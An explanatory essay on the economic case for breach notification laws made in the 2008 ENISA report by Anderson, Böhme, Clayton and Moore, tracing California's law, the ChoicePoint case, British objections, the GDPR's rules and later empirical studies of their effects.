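# The economic case for breach disclosure in "Security Economics and the Internal Market" (ENISA, 2008)

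## Why organisations under-protect data and keep failures quiet

Ross Anderson, Rainer Böhme, Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore wrote *Security Economics and the Internal Market* in 2008 for ENISA, the European Union's network and information security agency. The report contains fifteen recommendations on online crime and insecurity. The first is that the EU should pass a comprehensive breach notification law. Such laws require an organisation that has exposed data in its care to tell the people affected, an authority or both.

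Many American states already had breach disclosure laws at the time, and the EU had none. The case for an EU law rests on research, then less than ten years old, that treats insecurity as a problem of incentives. Engineers had mostly blamed system failures on bad design. In a survey of the field, *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore considered bad incentives at least as important a cause, and thought a system especially likely to fail when the person guarding it does not suffer from its failure. A company that stores its customers' records is in roughly that position. If a thief copies the records, the customers face the fraud, and the company may lose very little so long as nobody traces the theft back to it.

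### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

In an information asymmetry, one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, such as how secure a firm's systems are. The economist George Akerlof won a Nobel prize for the standard account of the damage this can do, and Anderson and colleagues retell it with simple numbers.

Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so a sensible buyer will offer no more than that. But nobody with a $2,000 car wants to sell it for $1,500, so the owners of good cars start to withdraw. If buyers come to think that only a quarter of the cars still on offer are good, the average value falls to $1,250 and they cut their offers to match, which drives off the remaining owners of good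 cars. The price ends up near $1,000 and only lemons are sold, even though some buyers would gladly have paid $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

Akerlof's own paper, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), contains a harsher version. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. With full information every car could find a buyer, but when buyers can't judge quality, no car sells at any price. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but buyers value the average car at only 1.5.

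Real markets are rarely that bleak, and the town's market collapses only because the sellers of good cars refuse the average price. If they would accept $1,400, everyone could trade at $1,500. They would still earn nothing extra for having a better car, which matters most for security. Akerlof observed that good quality mainly benefits sellers as a group, by raising their average, and hardly benefits the seller who supplied it. A firm therefore has little reason to spend money on quality that no customer can see.

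Buyers find it hard to judge a product's security. Anderson and Moore's survey *Information Security Economics* (2007) gives the example of two antivirus programs, one at $10 and a better one at $20. Users who cannot tell which is better have no reason to choose the more expensive one, so the makers compete on price alone. Software may be worse than used cars in one respect, because often even the vendor does not know how secure the product is.

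The same reasoning applies to any business that holds personal data. Shoppers can compare two online stores on price and delivery, but not on how they store card numbers, so a store that pays for better protection has higher costs and no easy way to prove that its protection is better. The buyer of a lemon soon finds out, when the car breaks down, whereas someone whose card number leaks sees only a strange charge on a statement, with nothing to link it to any one of the many stores that had the number. Anderson and colleagues note that fraud victims often cannot find out who is to blame, because the organisation that lost the data may have covered up the incident.

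### Costs that fall on somebody else

Even with better information, people who could prevent a harm may not do so if they have no stake in preventing it. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. The usual example in this literature is a home computer that criminals have infected and use to send spam, host fake bank pages or flood other people's websites with traffic. The owner typically suffers no direct harm, and the malware may even patch the machine to keep competing malware out. Anderson and colleagues compare connecting such a computer to the internet with burning a smoky coal fire.

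Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), drawing on the economist Hal Varian, illustrates the size of the gap with rough figures. A user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect herself, but not even $1 to stop her machine from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Nobody measured these amounts, but it is hard to dispute that users will spend more to protect themselves than to protect others. Varian proposed making the operators of the networks that the traffic comes from bear the cost of such attacks, since they can press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

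The cost of an infected computer falls on others by accident, but firms sometimes deliberately shift the cost of failures onto weaker customers or suppliers. The 2008 report calls this liability dumping. Software companies do it through licence terms that disclaim all responsibility for security flaws, and banks have done it by making their customers pay for fraud.

The best-known evidence in security economics comes from cash machines. As Anderson described in 2001, a bank in the United States that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to the bank's systems. American banks suffered much less fraud than British banks and spent less on security, even though British banks could pass on much of the cost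 of fraud to their customers.

Anderson had puzzled over this for years. In *Security Economics* (2012), a memoir of the field, Anderson credits Varian with suggesting the explanation in 2000, which was moral hazard. People become careless when somebody else shields them from loss. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take a customer's complaint seriously, so they grew lazy, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

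The comparison covers only a few countries, which surely differed in more than the burden of proof, and Anderson and Moore wrote in 2007 only that the pattern "may have been" moral hazard. Still, higher spending together with more fraud is an odd combination that too little spending can't explain, and carelessness about where the money goes explains it rather well.

### What secrecy does to engineers

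Anderson argues in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that some of that money went on the wrong threats because hardly anyone knew what the real ones were. The paper grew out of a lawsuit in which hundreds of customers sued British banks over "phantom withdrawals", debits they said they had never made. The customers' side hired Anderson as an expert, and he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, went through victims' statements and searched the literature.

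Most of the cash-machine thefts that Anderson found came from errors of implementation and management. They were far cruder than the attacks the security designers had prepared for, which would have taken the skills of a government codebreaking agency. Bank staff, for example, stole cards along with their PINs. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued both through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day.

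English banks blamed careless customers for disputed withdrawals because most happened near the customer's home or workplace. The banks held that a flaw in their computers would scatter such withdrawals at random around the country. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would produce the same pattern. Branch staff also chased complainants away, and the banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not monitor the fraud properly. In June 1992 the British minister responsible for bank regulation put errors at no more than two in the three million withdrawals made each day. Within months, under pressure from the lawsuit, the admitted rate rose to one in 34,000, more than forty times as high. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000, which would give a person who used a machine every week for fifty years about a one-in-four chance of having a problem.

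Anderson contrasted this with aviation. After a crash, experts from the airline, the insurer, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the aviation authority investigate. Journalists and politicians examine their findings, and flying instructors teach the lessons. Anderson thought this was perhaps the main reason a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was only about one in a million. Designers of cryptographic systems had no similar process. Governments, their main customers, kept failures secret, and the banks denied having any. Designers therefore kept guarding against possible failures while learning little about which ones were common.

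Anderson was working for one side in a court case, and the thieves and former employees interviewed were not a random sample. By his account, though, a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency confirmed in 1993 that military systems failed in much the same way. His comparison with aviation has a weakness that he did not dwell on. Everyone can see that an airliner has crashed, but a thief who copies a database leaves the original in place, and often only the owner is in a position to notice. Others therefore often learn of a breach only if the firm chooses to disclose it. A firm that does so faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who learn from its mistake. This is another externality, this time a positive one, and it gives each firm a reason to keep quiet even where all of them would gain if they all disclosed their breaches.

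### California's law and the ChoicePoint case

California was the first American state to require organisations to disclose data breaches. According to the law firm Littler, the law was prompted by a break-in at the state's own payroll database, which held personal and financial details of thousands of employees, including state legislators. The breach was reported only several weeks after it was discovered. The governor signed the law in September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

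The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) covers state agencies and any person or business that conducts business in California and owns or licenses computerised personal information. This means a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or an account or card number with the code needed to access it. If an unauthorised person acquires this information unencrypted, or the holder reasonably believes so, the holder must notify every affected California resident "without unreasonable delay". It may delay the notice if the police decide that notifying people would impede a criminal investigation. A company that stores the data for somebody else must alert the owner immediately. Where notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the holder may instead use email, its website and the major statewide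 media. Customers injured by a violation can sue for damages. The bill does not require a report to any regulator or central register.

Anderson and colleagues attribute two aims to the law. It was meant to give people the chance to protect themselves, for instance by locking their credit files so that a thief could not borrow in their name, and to give companies a reason to keep data secure in the first place. The legislators' findings in the bill, that identity theft was growing fast and that its victims had to act quickly, mainly support the first aim. The second is clearest in the treatment of encryption. A firm generally does not have to notify anyone if the stolen records were encrypted, so it can avoid sending an embarrassing letter by making the data useless to thieves.

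The law drew little attention outside California for its first year and a half, until the case of ChoicePoint, a Georgia-based data broker that sold personal information, including Social Security numbers and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. Criminals obtained data from ChoicePoint without breaking into its computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had accepted them as customers although they lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. The FTC also alleged that ChoicePoint failed to tighten its checks even after subpoenas had alerted it to fraud going back to 2001.

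ChoicePoint's data leaked in October 2004, but the company told no victims until February 2005, as the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in a post titled *ChoicePoint*. It first wrote only to Californians, because no other state's law required a letter. The head of California's privacy office said of the company, "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody." Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reported 35,000 letters, with nearly 145,000 people then thought to be affected. ChoicePoint agreed to notify the rest after the attorneys general of 19 states pressed it to.

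The breach affected more than 163,000 people by the final count, and the FTC later linked it to at least 800 cases of identity theft. In 2006 ChoicePoint settled for $15 million, made up of a $10 million civil penalty and $5 million in redress for consumers, without admitting that it had broken the law. The charges concerned whom it had sold credit reports to and what it had promised about privacy, not its slowness in telling the victims. California's notification law brought the breach into public view, after which the company's share price fell.

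The used-car comparison also fits ChoicePoint less well than it would fit an online store. The people in ChoicePoint's files were not its customers and had never chosen it, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere however much they knew. The harm to them was purely an externality. Encryption would not have helped either, because the company itself gave readable reports to buyers it had approved.

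Other states reacted quickly. By April 2005, 26 states were considering notification bills, and 22 passed one that year, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures in Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). By the time Anderson and colleagues were writing, at least 34 states had followed California, but their laws differed. Some let a company stay silent if it judged that there was "no risk", which returned the decision to the party with the most to gain from silence. Several required companies to notify the state's own residents first, which was hard for companies with customers across the country. These differences led to calls for a single federal law, but none of the bills in Congress had got far.

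## The 2008 report's argument for a breach notification law

The EU could still avoid the American patchwork by starting with a single law. In August 2007 ENISA invited tenders for a study of barriers and incentives for network security in the EU's single market, and Anderson and three colleagues won the contract in September. They reviewed the research, talked to senior managers at several companies, and presented draft recommendations to European officials, industry representatives and campaign groups in Brussels on 10 December. They settled the text before the end of the month. ENISA dates the report 31 January 2008, but *Security Economics and European Policy* (2008), an abridged version by Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, gives 7 March as the publication date. The recommendations are the authors' own and do not commit ENISA.

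By their account, almost all the proposals, including the breach law, had wide support at the Brussels meeting. Internet providers objected far more to a proposal to make them pay for their customers' infected machines than to the breach law. ENISA published fifteen outside comments on the report in June 2008. According to Clayton's 2008 talk *Security Economics and Network Security*, seven came from operators of internet exchange points, where networks connect to swap traffic, and several of these operators objected to a recommendation about themselves.

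Anderson and colleagues group the economic obstacles to security into five categories: information asymmetries, externalities, liability dumping, lack of diversity in software and networks, and fragmented laws and policing. They put breach notification under information asymmetries. For externalities they propose stronger measures, such as a fixed scale of damages against internet providers that are slow to disconnect an infected machine after someone reports it. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a disclosure law also makes a firm pay for some of the harm it would otherwise leave to its customers. Much of the argument for the law depends on this effect.

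### Why the information stays hidden

"Security Economics and the Internal Market" first argues that victims cannot trace who lost their data, so they can neither claim compensation nor take their business elsewhere. Reliable figures on which organisations lose data, and how, would let customers and regulators act on the general pattern even if victims could not trace individual losses. But many of the available figures came from parties with an interest in what they showed.

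The best example of unreliable statistics in "Security Economics and the Internal Market" comes from the security company Symantec. Its report on the first half of 2007 showed the share of malicious programs that threaten confidential data rising to 65%, from 53% in the previous six months. But Symantec's previous report had put the figure for those six months at 66%. Each of its four latest reports had revised older figures downwards in this way, so the threat always seemed to be growing, although the revised figures fluctuated around 50%. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether Symantec meant to mislead. Other parties also have reasons to distort their numbers. Internet providers gain by undercounting the infected machines on their networks, and a hacked company that wants police attention may inflate its losses more than tenfold. Anderson recalled that when he worked for a large bank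 in the late 1980s, security salesmen accused him of lying after he truthfully told them it had suffered only a few modest losses from electronic crime.

Firms that suffer breaches could supply better figures, but they have reasons to keep quiet. The report lists five, adapted from the economists Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose: loss of reputation and trust, legal claims, a fall in the share price, showing attackers that the firm is weak, and managers' fears for their own jobs. In a 2007 survey by the Computer Security Institute, an American body, bad publicity was the most common reason given for not reporting a security problem, but only 26% of respondents named it, and most respondents worked for large companies. Managers' fear for their jobs deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it may lead them to hide a breach even when disclosing it would benefit shareholders.

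Firms could tell one another what went wrong without telling the public, but free-riding discourages this. Once one firm has paid testers to find a hole in a widely used program and shared the result, its competitors can fix the hole without paying for the testing. British banks had a further reason not to cooperate against phishing, in which criminals use fake bank websites to collect passwords. One bank lost £34 million of the £36 million that phishing cost British banks in 2006, so the others had little to gain by helping.

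ENISA had identified about 100 possible sources of security data and invited the main holders to a workshop, where they showed very little desire to share anything they did not already publish. They did support a wiki linking to one another's reports, a closed mailing list and perhaps an occasional meeting. The US government had encouraged each critical industry to set up a centre for exchanging security information, but many of these centres were reportedly moribund.

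Voluntary sharing sometimes works. Banks and other targets of phishing set up the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which circulates a common list of fake websites. Most of the companies that compete to get such sites removed belong to it. Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts this kind of cooperation in highly competitive industries. Unlike a list of a firm's own breaches, however, a list of criminals' websites embarrasses nobody.

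### What a duty to disclose changes

A breach notification law would require firms to disclose breaches that they would not report voluntarily. Victims would learn that they are at risk, the notices would provide data on breaches, and careless firms would suffer bad publicity. Anderson and colleagues liked the idea partly because legislators would not have to specify how firms should protect data or impose strict liability, under which a firm would pay for the harm from a breach whether or not it was at fault. The law would rely instead on "naming and shaming". Clayton had made the same case in August 2007 on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. He conceded that a duty just to tell people might sound rather weak, but companies dislike the publicity and can avoid it by encrypting their laptops.

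As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year. A breach would cost the firm €1 million and its customers €9 million. A safeguard costing €300,000 a year would cut the chance to 5%. The table multiplies each loss by its probability.

| Whose losses | Expected loss without safeguard | Expected loss with safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alone, breach stays secret | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
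| Firm and customers together | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Firm alone, disclosure costs it €5 million | €600,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Firm alone, disclosure costs it €6 million | €700,000 | €350,000 | €350,000 |

A firm that can keep its breaches secret will not spend €300,000 on a safeguard that saves it only €50,000, even though the safeguard would prevent €500,000 of harm and leave society €200,000 better off. If the law forces the firm to disclose breaches, and disclosure costs it €5 million in lost customers, lawsuits, paperwork and other expenses, the safeguard saves the firm exactly the €300,000 it costs. If disclosure costs even slightly more, the firm comes out ahead by buying the safeguard. The law creates this incentive without specifying which safeguard to buy or making the firm pay for its customers' losses.

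The example also shows a weakness of breach notification laws. The firm's incentive would match society's if disclosure cost it €9 million, the same as the harm to its customers, but the law doesn't set that cost. It depends on how widely the press covers the breach and how easily customers can leave. If disclosure cost €1 million, the firm would still decline the safeguard. If it cost €20 million, the firm would pay up to €1.05 million a year to prevent €500,000 of harm. A legislator can at least adjust a fixed penalty, such as the one the report recommends for internet providers, whereas a breach law gives up that control in return for simplicity.

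The comparison with car theft in "Security Economics and the Internal Market" suggests that publicity alone is sometimes not enough. The British government publishes an annual index of the most frequently stolen models, and thefts fell considerably after it began, though the report acknowledges that it is hard to prove the index was the cause. The report also describes how car makers kept fitting locks that thieves could easily bypass until car crime surged after the fall of the Iron Curtain. German insurers, which were paying for the thefts, then pressed the manufacturers to fit electronic keys, and theft dropped across Europe.

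### What the American figures could show

The only large body of evidence came from the United States. Anderson and colleagues plotted breach reports by month from 2000, using those collected by contributors to attrition.org, a non-profit security website. The number of reports rose from 2004 onwards, soon after California's law took effect. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which keeps a similar database, had counted more than 215 million exposed records. The median breach exposed 8,000 records, but a few were far larger, including those at the retailer TJX (94 million) and the card processor CardSystems (40 million).

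"Security Economics and the Internal Market" takes the rise in reported breaches as a sign that the laws were having an effect, which is reasonable if that means an effect on reporting. More reports do not necessarily mean more breaches, and they do not show that firms were protecting data better. Hacking's share of reported breaches also fell, from more than half in 2003 to 15% in 2007. Hacking may have become less important, or companies may have begun to report lost laptops that they would once have kept quiet about.

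The figures also leave out many small breaches. Only a few states, including New York, required firms to notify a central body, so a company elsewhere could write to the people affected without journalists or researchers finding out. The true median is therefore probably below 8,000. Clayton told a conference in September 2008 that studies had found no apparent effect of disclosure on identity theft, although disclosure could move share prices and, anecdotally, had raised the profile of chief security officers.

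### A cash machine in Cambridge

In October 2007 somebody found a skimmer on a cash machine in St Andrews Street, Cambridge. A skimmer fits over the card slot and copies the card's magnetic strip while a small camera records the PIN. Skimmers were on sale online for $500. Criminals then copy the cards and use them in machines that still accept the magnetic strip. The police warned the public, and local people who heard the news on the radio could check their statements and get their money back.

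Anderson and colleagues ask what would have happened to a German businessman who used the machine and flew home the next day. He would probably never have heard the warning. If he had complained to his bank about withdrawals he had not made, it would most likely have held him liable because his card had a chip and somebody had used the correct PIN. The machine's operator knew about the skimmer, but the businessman did not, so his bank could make him pay for the withdrawals. Local customers had better protection than foreign ones, which Anderson and colleagues saw as a problem for the single market as well as for the police.

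The report argues that under a law like California's, the bank would have to notify everyone who had used the machine while the skimmer could have been in place, whether or not they were its own customers. That reading is not obvious, because California's law covers computerised data that a business owns or licenses, and a skimmer takes its data from the card. However, Clayton said in his talk that American victims of skimmed machines were notified directly, while Europeans had to rely on the media, if they heard at all.

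British banks objected that contacting other banks' customers would be inconvenient. The authors reply that the same banks' American operations seem to have no difficulty complying with the law there. This answers the complaint about inconvenience, but it does not show that the notices are worth sending.

In November 2007, as part of a review of telecommunications law, the European Commission proposed requiring telecoms companies to give notification when a breach of network security exposed personal data. The duty would not have applied to other companies, so it would not have helped the users of the Cambridge cash machine or the people in ChoicePoint's files.

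### What the law should contain

The report therefore recommends one EU breach notification law for every sector of the economy. Organisations would have to notify the individuals affected, as in California, and also a central clearing house, which would receive every notice so that the press, investors, researchers and regulators could find even the smallest breaches. This would fill the gap in the American data. It would also help when press coverage fades. The report notes that the novelty of breach stories soon wore off in the United States, and only very large or unusual breaches still made the news. A law that relies on shaming firms loses force as people stop paying attention, but an investor or regulator could still look up a firm in the clearing house's register.

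The other demands concern the notices themselves. Some American companies had hidden the bad news in pages of marketing material, so the law should set minimum standards of clarity. Many notices had puzzled their recipients, so each should give practical advice on how to limit the damage. Elsewhere, the report calls for the published data on each incident to be as detailed as possible, including the method of attack and the number of records affected.

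"Security Economics and the Internal Market" does not say how serious a breach must be before the duty to notify applies. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, had been more careful a few months earlier. It too wanted a central reporting system and clear notification letters, but it also asked for a definition of a breach that took account of how sensitive the lost data were and how easily somebody could read them.

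### Do careful firms have nothing to fear?

Anderson and colleagues write, "Competent firms have nothing to fear from breach notification." They think such firms should welcome a notification law because careless rivals, which can now save money on security without consequence, would be exposed and lose customers.

This is too strong, because breaches are partly a matter of luck. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholars Mark Verstraete and Tal Zarsky, who point out that a firm may neglect security and escape a breach, or invest in it and suffer one anyway.

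In the illustrative figures above, a careful firm, which buys the safeguard, still has a 5% chance of a breach each year, compared with 10% for a careless firm. If each year is independent of the others, about 40% of careful firms will have at least one breach within ten years, while about 35% of careless firms will have none. If four firms in five are careful, two thirds of breach notices will come from careful firms because there are more of them, so a customer who takes a notice as proof of carelessness will usually be wrong.

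On average, the careful firm still does better than the careless one. If disclosure costs €5 million, the careful firm can expect to lose €250,000 a year from it and the careless firm €500,000. That difference is enough for the incentive argument, but the law still costs careful firms money. How fairly it treats them depends on whether outsiders can tell bad luck from neglect, which would be easier if the notice explained how the attackers got in. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues want regulators to consider luck when deciding on fines. Regulators can investigate a breach, but most customers have only the notification letter to go on.

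### The objections of the British government and the banks

The Lords committee had published its recommendations in August 2007, after an inquiry into personal internet security. It called for Britain to pass a breach notification law without waiting for the EU to act. Clayton had spent the previous year as the committee's specialist adviser, so its report and the ENISA report are not independent, though the committee heard many other witnesses.

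In *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the House of Lords* (October 2007), the UK government rejected the idea of a breach notification law. It argued that bad publicity already gave companies a powerful reason to protect data, and that American states had passed such laws in place of general privacy legislation, which Britain already had. It added that a "strong body of opinion" doubted the laws had changed corporate behaviour much, and that they might even have made consumers indifferent to security warnings and less confident in the internet. The government preferred companies to routinely contact the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, who could discuss precautions with them and might decide that there was no point in alarming customers. But it agreed with the peers that there was no obvious reason to single out telecoms companies.

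The point about publicity is the weakest of these, because a breach that a company keeps secret brings no publicity. The doubts about American results were fair in 2007, when hardly anyone had measured them. But the government also refused to accept that companies were losing more personal data than before. Clayton replied in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Government ignores Personal Internet Security* that there were no British figures to support or refute this. A notification law would have begun to produce such figures.

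A few weeks later the government announced a breach of its own. The tax authority had sent two disks containing its child benefit database to the National Audit Office, and they had gone missing on the way. The disks held personal data, including bank account details, on about 25 million people.

When the peers reopened their inquiry in February 2008, APACS, the British payments association, put the banks' case in writing. It argued that mandatory disclosure laws had rarely achieved what their supporters intended. It said many notices concerned breaches that could do hardly any harm, and recipients had no way to judge the risk. It wanted thresholds tied to the actual level of potential harm. This is a stronger objection than inconvenience, and the report's calls for clear wording and practical advice answer only part of it, since even a well-written letter about a trivial breach wastes the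 reader's attention. The report's proposed clearing house could help, although the report does not explain how. A law could require firms to report minor breaches to this central body and send letters only about those that put people at real risk.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported in *Personal Internet Security* (2008) that Baroness Vadera, the business minister, thought it very difficult to draft a law that set the right level for informing individuals, which was "really about proportionality and significance". The committee agreed that the level was key but stood by its recommendation. The minister told the committee that the government's data security reviews, set up after the loss of the disks, would cover the question.

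## What Europe enacted after 2008, and what studies of such laws found

The EU adopted its first breach notification law in November 2009, but it covered only telecoms companies and internet providers. The Commission proposed the law before the 2008 report appeared, so the idea did not come from Anderson and colleagues. *Data breach notifications in the EU* (Rockelmann, Budd and Vorisek, 2011), a study for ENISA, describes the law's terms. A provider had to tell a national authority about any breach of personal data "without undue delay", and also tell its customers if the breach was likely to harm their data or privacy. It did not have to tell customers if it satisfied the authority that outsiders could not read the data. The authority could audit providers, penalise them and order them to notify customers.

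Some regulators had few staff to handle breach notices. One that Rockelmann and colleagues surveyed had assigned two of its 21 employees to the task, for 15 to 20% of their time.

### The general duty under the GDPR

The EU extended the duty to other sectors with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018. Under Articles 33 and 34, what an organisation must do after a breach depends on the risk to people. If the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, such as the loss of a well-encrypted laptop when the organisation still has the key and another copy of the data, it only has to record the breach internally. If there is some risk, it must notify its supervisory authority, the national data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, and can send further details later. If the risk is high, as it often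 is with health records, it must also tell the people affected.

This supplies the threshold that the 2008 report left out, and partly addresses the British banks' complaint about pointless letters. The organisation judges the risk first, as in the American states with a "no risk" exemption, but the authority can overrule a decision not to tell the people affected. An organisation that fails to notify faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

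| Demand in the 2008 report | Telecoms law of 2009 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on every sector | Telecoms and internet providers only | Public and private organisations generally |
| Notices to the people affected | If harm to their data or privacy is likely | If the risk to them is high |
| Notices to a central body | National authority | National supervisory authority |
| A register open to press, investors and researchers | Not required | Not required |
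| Clear wording and practical advice | Advice required | Both required |

The largest gap is the lack of a public clearing house. European authorities receive the notices but have no duty to publish them, whereas ten American states were publishing details of breaches by 2019, including the notification letters. The EU's reasons for the law may help explain the difference. According to *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2018), the EU acted mainly to give people a right to know what had happened to their data, and spreading information about security was a lesser concern.

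Outsiders therefore have little more than national totals, which are hard to interpret. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues calculated from early GDPR figures that Dutch organisations sent 15,417 notices per 100,000 firms, compared with 141 in Italy and 108 in Spain. Differences in security surely don't explain the whole gap. Dutch firms may detect more breaches or report more often out of caution, but nobody can check this without details of the breaches.

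In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Organisations would have to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, and would have 96 hours to do so. That would abolish the middle level of risk, so regulators would lose the notices from which they learn about less serious breaches. The Commission also wanted a single EU portal for incident reports. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council prefers a separate portal in each country. Under either plan, firms would file reports through a portal, but the public could not read them there.

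The Council also wants to revise which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). None of this is law yet, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed a position. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned in mid-November.

### Effects on identity theft

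Nearly all the evidence on the effects of breach disclosure laws comes from the United States, where states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare the results. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti made this comparison using identity theft complaints, and estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

Complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never complain and few know how the thief got their details. The laws may also have prompted more people to complain, which would make the true reduction larger than the estimate.

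Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2022) separates the laws by type. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues' summary, a basic duty to disclose had only small effects, but reports of identity fraud fell by about 10% where firms also had to notify a state regulator. This supports the 2008 report's view that letters to individuals are not enough, although states that involved a regulator may also have been stricter in other ways.

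Slow notices may be one reason why the effects are small. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, examined 430 notification letters that four states published in 2014. On average, firms sent the letter 44 days after discovering the breach and 102 days after the breach itself, which gave thieves more than three months to use the data before victims could react. The GDPR's 72-hour limit would not necessarily have helped, because it applies to notifying the authority, not the people affected.

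### Effects on firms' security

In 2019, Raviv Murciano-Goroff tested whether the laws made firms protect data better by using archived records to reconstruct when about 214,000 companies had updated their web server software, before and after California's law. Out-of-date software lets attackers exploit flaws that the maker has already fixed. Companies headquartered in California updated one to four weeks earlier than the others.

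That is a modest gain, and it concerns only one precaution. Prompt updates don't protect the data on a lost laptop and would not have prevented the ChoicePoint leak. The comparison may understate the effect, because California's law covered firms elsewhere that held Californians' data, and some of them probably improved their security too.

European evidence is thinner. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues think that organisations took security more seriously after the EU adopted the GDPR, but they acknowledge that the effect of breach notices is hard to separate from that of the GDPR's other rules and its large fines.

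### What disclosure costs a firm

Researchers have mostly estimated the cost of disclosure with event studies, which compare a company's share price just after an announcement with the price expected without it. Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Telang found in 2006 that shares fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach. In 2004, Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan had found a larger fall of 2.1% within two days for security breaches in general.

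For a company worth €1 billion, those losses would be €6 million and €21 million. In the earlier illustration, €6 million was enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But event studies cover only companies with traded shares and only breaches that became public, and a fall over two days may not last. Myung Ko and Carlos Dorantes (2006) found little long-term economic effect, and breached firms' sales rose. Nieuwesteeg and Faure plotted the share price of the American retailer Target around its huge breach in December 2013 and could not distinguish the day from ordinary price movements.

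They argue that managers' fears matter more than firms' actual losses. They quote a blog comment about a telecoms company whose head of IT security had one main measure of success: "Don't show up in the Wall Street Journal for a security breach." The argument is plausible, though mistaken fears may fade as managers see other companies survive breaches.

### Breaches that never become public

A firm that hides a breach avoids most of these costs. Bisogni and colleagues tried to estimate how many breaches the public never hears about. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 listed by the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center and compared the number of breaches per firm across states with different laws, adjusting for each state's mix of industries.

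States whose attorney general published the notification letters had 43% more publicly known breaches than otherwise similar states. Where firms had to notify an attorney general who did not publish the letters, the difference was only 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. States that required firms to notify credit agencies had 34% more known breaches, and states that exempted breaches the firm judged harmless had 21% fewer. Caps on penalties and a right for customers to sue made no significant difference.

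The first result is partly automatic, since publishing the letter about a breach makes the breach public, but it is directly relevant to the clearing house. By this measure, the GDPR resembles the American laws under which a regulator receives the notices and the public learns little more than before.

The researchers estimated that the public would have known of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had published its letters, required notices to credit agencies and abolished the exemption. The estimate assumes that firms in the same industry suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. The data also assign each breach to the state where the firm has its headquarters, which may not be where the breach happened or where the customers live.

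Even the higher figure excludes breaches that firms never detected. Retailers and other general businesses had the fewest known breaches per firm, but an unusually large share of those breaches came from hacking and an unusually small share from accidental disclosure. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many of these firms fail to notice their breaches.

### The difficulty of penalising silence

This kind of ignorance makes it harder for a regulator to punish concealment. Rainer Böhme, who co-wrote the 2008 report, and Stefan Laube examined the problem in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016). Their model has a regulator and two identical firms with connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The regulator decides how often to audit.

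A firm that reports a breach pays a disclosure cost. The benefit goes to the other firm, because the authority passes on advice about how to stop the attack from spreading. Without audits, therefore, neither firm reports anything, however large the penalty on paper. An audit in the model always uncovers an unreported breach, and the firm then pays both the disclosure cost and a penalty. If D is the disclosure cost, S the penalty and a the chance of an audit, reporting is the cheaper choice when

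D ≤ a × (D + S).

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that disclosure costs the firm €5 million and the chance of an audit is 10%. To deter the firm from hiding a breach, getting caught must cost it at least €50 million. Disclosure accounts for €5 million of this, so the penalty must be at least €45 million. If the chance of an audit is 1%, the penalty must be at least €495 million. Under the GDPR, a fine of €45 million for failing to notify is possible only if the firm's turnover is at least €2.25 billion. For a firm with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €10 million, which would be enough only if the regulator caught at least one in three concealed breaches.

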